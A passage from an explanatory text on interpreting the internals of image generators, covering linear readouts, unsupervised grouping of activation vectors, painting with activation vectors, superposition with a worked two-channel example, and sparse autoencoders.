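| Progressive GAN | 65.5% / 66.5% | 33.2% / 34.3% | 51.3% / 53.0% |
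| StyleGAN | 69.1% / 70.5% | 39.9% / 43.3% | 35.4% / 37.8% |
| StyleGAN2 | 79.7% / 81.0% | 53.9% / 55.8% | 37.7% / 38.7% |

The weighted sum performs nearly as well as the network in every case, with the largest gap for StyleGAN's bedrooms. It also needs few examples. For StyleGAN2 faces, it averages 55.6% after training on one labelled picture and 70.2% after 16. The weighted sum's success is more informative than the network's because its weights are the same at every pixel and for every picture. A sufficiently powerful network could always recover the objects from r, since r determines the whole picture.

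We can't tell from these results how much worse a single channel would do, because the comparison was with networks. Comparing them with the dining-room channel's IoU of 0.34 for tables would put the channel at an unfair disadvantage, because Xu and Zheng average over different classes and use all the layers at once, including late ones with fine grids and sharp edges. A fairer test would take one layer of one generator and score its best channel, its best 16 channels and all its channels against the same labels.

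A good readout also doesn't prove that the generator uses the direction. Suppose domes in a church generator's pictures always have sky around them. A readout could then use sky channels to help predict domes, but turning up those channels would not produce a dome. Xu and Zheng edited pictures by searching for a new random vector whose picture had the desired layout. They did not directly change activations along the directions inside the generator, so their edits don't test whether the generator uses them.

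### Grouping cells instead of channels

All the combinations described so far need labels. In *Editing in Style* (2020), Collins, Bala and colleagues group the cells of a layer without labels. Each cell has an activation vector, which is the list of all the channel values at that cell. They group cells with similar vectors, regardless of where the cells lie or which picture they come from.

Spherical k-means groups the cells of a layer by comparing only the proportions within each cell's list of channel values. With two channels, cells with the values (8, 2) and (4, 1) count as identical, while (2, 8) is quite different. The program alternates between assigning every cell to the group with the closest typical list and recomputing the typical lists. When the groups from a 32×32 layer of StyleGAN are enlarged and laid over the pictures, they cover things like eyes in faces and pillows in bedrooms.

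A map of these groups looks like a set of masks, but it has no threshold, and every cell belongs to exactly one group. The map doesn't show how strongly the channels were active, because cells whose channels are active in the same proportions look the same at any strength. A group of cells over the eyes also doesn't identify the channels responsible, so Collins and colleagues use a separate measure to relate channels to regions. Kafri and colleagues group the pixels in a similar way across all 6,048 of StyleGAN's feature-map channels. A person then names the groups and merges any that cover the same thing, which takes a few minutes for each kind of picture.

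Groups found this way don't always follow the boundaries people would draw. In *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2022) found that ordinary grouping splits hair into several pieces and misses small features such as eyebrows and lips. To see why, they used labels to compute each class's average vector, then assigned every pixel to the class with the nearest average. This method scored a mean IoU of 49.6% on StyleGAN2 faces, compared with 82.7% for a learned weighted sum. For a Progressive GAN, the figures were 41.8% and 69.3%.

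Even with perfect averages, distance to the average is a poor basis for grouping. Blond and black hair might lie far apart in a layer, with an average that resembles neither, yet a single boundary could still separate both from skin. Xu and colleagues therefore start with many small groups and fit a linear boundary for each. They repeatedly merge the group with the worst boundary into the one it is most easily confused with. This did better than the usual grouping methods in most of their comparisons.

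### Painting with all the channels of a cell

Herdt and Maass (2024), in *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, also work with activation vectors, but they generate pictures to show what a vector does, since a heatmap shows only where it is. They copy the vector from one cell of a generated image, write it into every cell of the layer, and run the rest of the generator. A vector from an animal's coat, for example, fills the picture with fur.

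Copying one vector into many cells doesn't work for every vector. A vector taken from an eye produces one long, stretched eye, because an eye needs something different around it. For such vectors, Herdt and Maass write the copies in small blocks and leave the original values between them, which gives a grid of separate eyes. Blocks of 2×2 or 3×3 cells worked best.

To sort the two kinds automatically, the researchers made both pictures for each of 2,048 vectors from a 16×16 layer of StyleGAN2, then compared the two pictures using the features of an image classifier. Fur looks much the same in both pictures but eyes look different, so low similarity indicates a vector that depends on contrast with its surroundings.

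A user can also paint with a vector by writing it into chosen cells of an existing picture. Herdt and Maass argue that replacing the whole vector makes it possible to paint a structure into any context, whereas painting with sets of channels would not make a door appear in the sky. This is plausible, since inserting 20 door channels leaves 492 channels of sky in the cell, while replacing all 512 leaves none. But they support the claim with example pictures, not with a count like the one from the 640,000 door insertions, and later layers still mix in values from neighbouring cells.

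The method has a further limitation in StyleGAN2, where style values enter again at every later layer, so the same vector can produce different-looking results in different pictures. The method also changes every channel at once, so a researcher can't tell from a successful painting which channels mattered. Finding that out requires changing channels singly or in small sets.

### More concepts than channels

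A layer may also represent more concepts than it has channels, which is called superposition. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) gives the usual explanation, drawing on a 2022 account by Elhage and colleagues. Each concept has its own direction, the directions overlap slightly, and only a few concepts are present at once, so a weighted sum of channels can still recover each concept.

Imagine a church generator with only two channels, A and B, that has to represent trees, domes and windows. It can space their directions evenly around a circle:

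tree = (0.87, 0.5), dome = (−0.87, 0.5), window = (0, −1)

To put a tree in a cell at strength 10, the generator multiplies the tree direction by 10. The last three columns of the table show the score for each concept, which is the weighted sum of A and B with that concept's direction as the weights:

| The cell contains | A | B | Tree score | Dome score | Window score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
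| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tree | 8.7 | 5 | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| A dome | −8.7 | 5 | −5 | 10 | −5 |
| A window | 0 | −10 | −5 | −5 | 10 |

Channel A's heatmap is bright on trees, dark on domes and neutral on windows. With a threshold of 4, its mask covers the trees exactly, so A would look like a perfect tree channel. Channel B's heatmap is equally bright on trees and domes, and its mask covers both. A viewer might call B a channel for rounded shapes against the sky, and a strip of top-activating images would probably support that label.

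No mask shows the windows, although B is further from zero for windows than for anything else. Because those values are negative, only a colour map with separate colours for negative values would reveal them. But thresholding the three scores at 5 identifies every tree, dome and window without error.

The scheme depends on the cells being mostly empty. If a cell contains a tree and a window, the values add up to (8.7, −5), and the tree and window scores are only 5 each. If it contains a tree, a wall and a window, the values cancel to (0, 0), the same as an empty cell. This could be a problem in layer4, where each cell corresponds to a 32-pixel square that can easily contain parts of all three.

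The number of directions that can fit with little overlap grows exponentially with the number of channels. In the example, any two directions have an overlap (the sum of the products of their entries) of −0.5, whereas two random directions among 512 channels typically overlap by only about 0.04.

It is unclear whether image GANs do this. If the 65 sofa channels are near copies of each other, they suggest that the generator has plenty of channels rather than too few. But each could also carry something else at moderate or negative values, which masks would not show. The channel that people labelled "sofa" and dissection labelled "ceiling" may be an example, or it may represent some unnamed property that sofas and ceilings share.

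### Sparse autoencoders

When nobody knows the directions in advance, researchers can look for them with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Baker used. It turns each activation vector r into a longer, mostly inactive list z and then rebuilds r from it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* gives the standard form:

z = Π( W(r − a) + b )

rebuilt r = Dz + a

W, D, a and b are learned, and Π sets most entries to zero, for example all the negative ones. Training reduces the squared difference between r and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for many active entries. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction.

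In the two-channel example, suppose W holds the three directions, a is 0 and every entry of b is −5. A tree cell has the scores 10, −5 and −5. Adding b gives 5, −10 and −10, and applying Π gives 5, 0 and 0. If the columns of D are the three directions doubled, the result is (8.7, 5), the original cell. The window feature is active only on windows, although neither channel had a bright spot on the windows.

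A feature, like a channel, has one value in each cell, so researchers also display it as a heatmap or a mask. The automatic descriptions of text-to-image diffusion models relied on such overlays, and Baker scores features against object outlines, much as dissection scores channels. The choices of enlargement, colour and thresholds therefore matter as much for features as for single channels.

Both of those studies looked inside diffusion models, not GANs. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, also studied diffusion models, but from the outside. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a network that takes pictures as input, and compared real photographs with pictures generated from the same captions. For each feature they computed

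δ = 1 / (1 + exp(average in real pictures − average in generated pictures))

A δ of 0.5 means the averages are equal. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. The models generated too few bird feeders and DVD discs, and too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds. This method identifies gaps in what a generator produces, but it can't trace them to channels because the features belong to DINOv2.

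A viewer can't practically look through every feature of an autoencoder that large. If looking through 512 channels takes an afternoon or two, 32,000 features would take at least 60 afternoons. Someone has to choose which features to look at or have a program name them, which brings back the usual problems with top-activating images.

Autoencoder features may not be the right units either. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests autoencoders on artificial data in which concepts form a tree, with general concepts above more specific ones. Standard autoencoders did not recover this structure faithfully. The paper's alternative picks the feature that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. This method preserved the relations within and between levels. A generator's concepts may well form such trees, since objects have parts, such as the arms and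 cushions of a sofa.

Some concepts may need more than a single direction to represent them. The paper cites evidence from other work that networks represent the days of the week with several dimensions together. The waves in StyleGAN3 may also need more than one direction.
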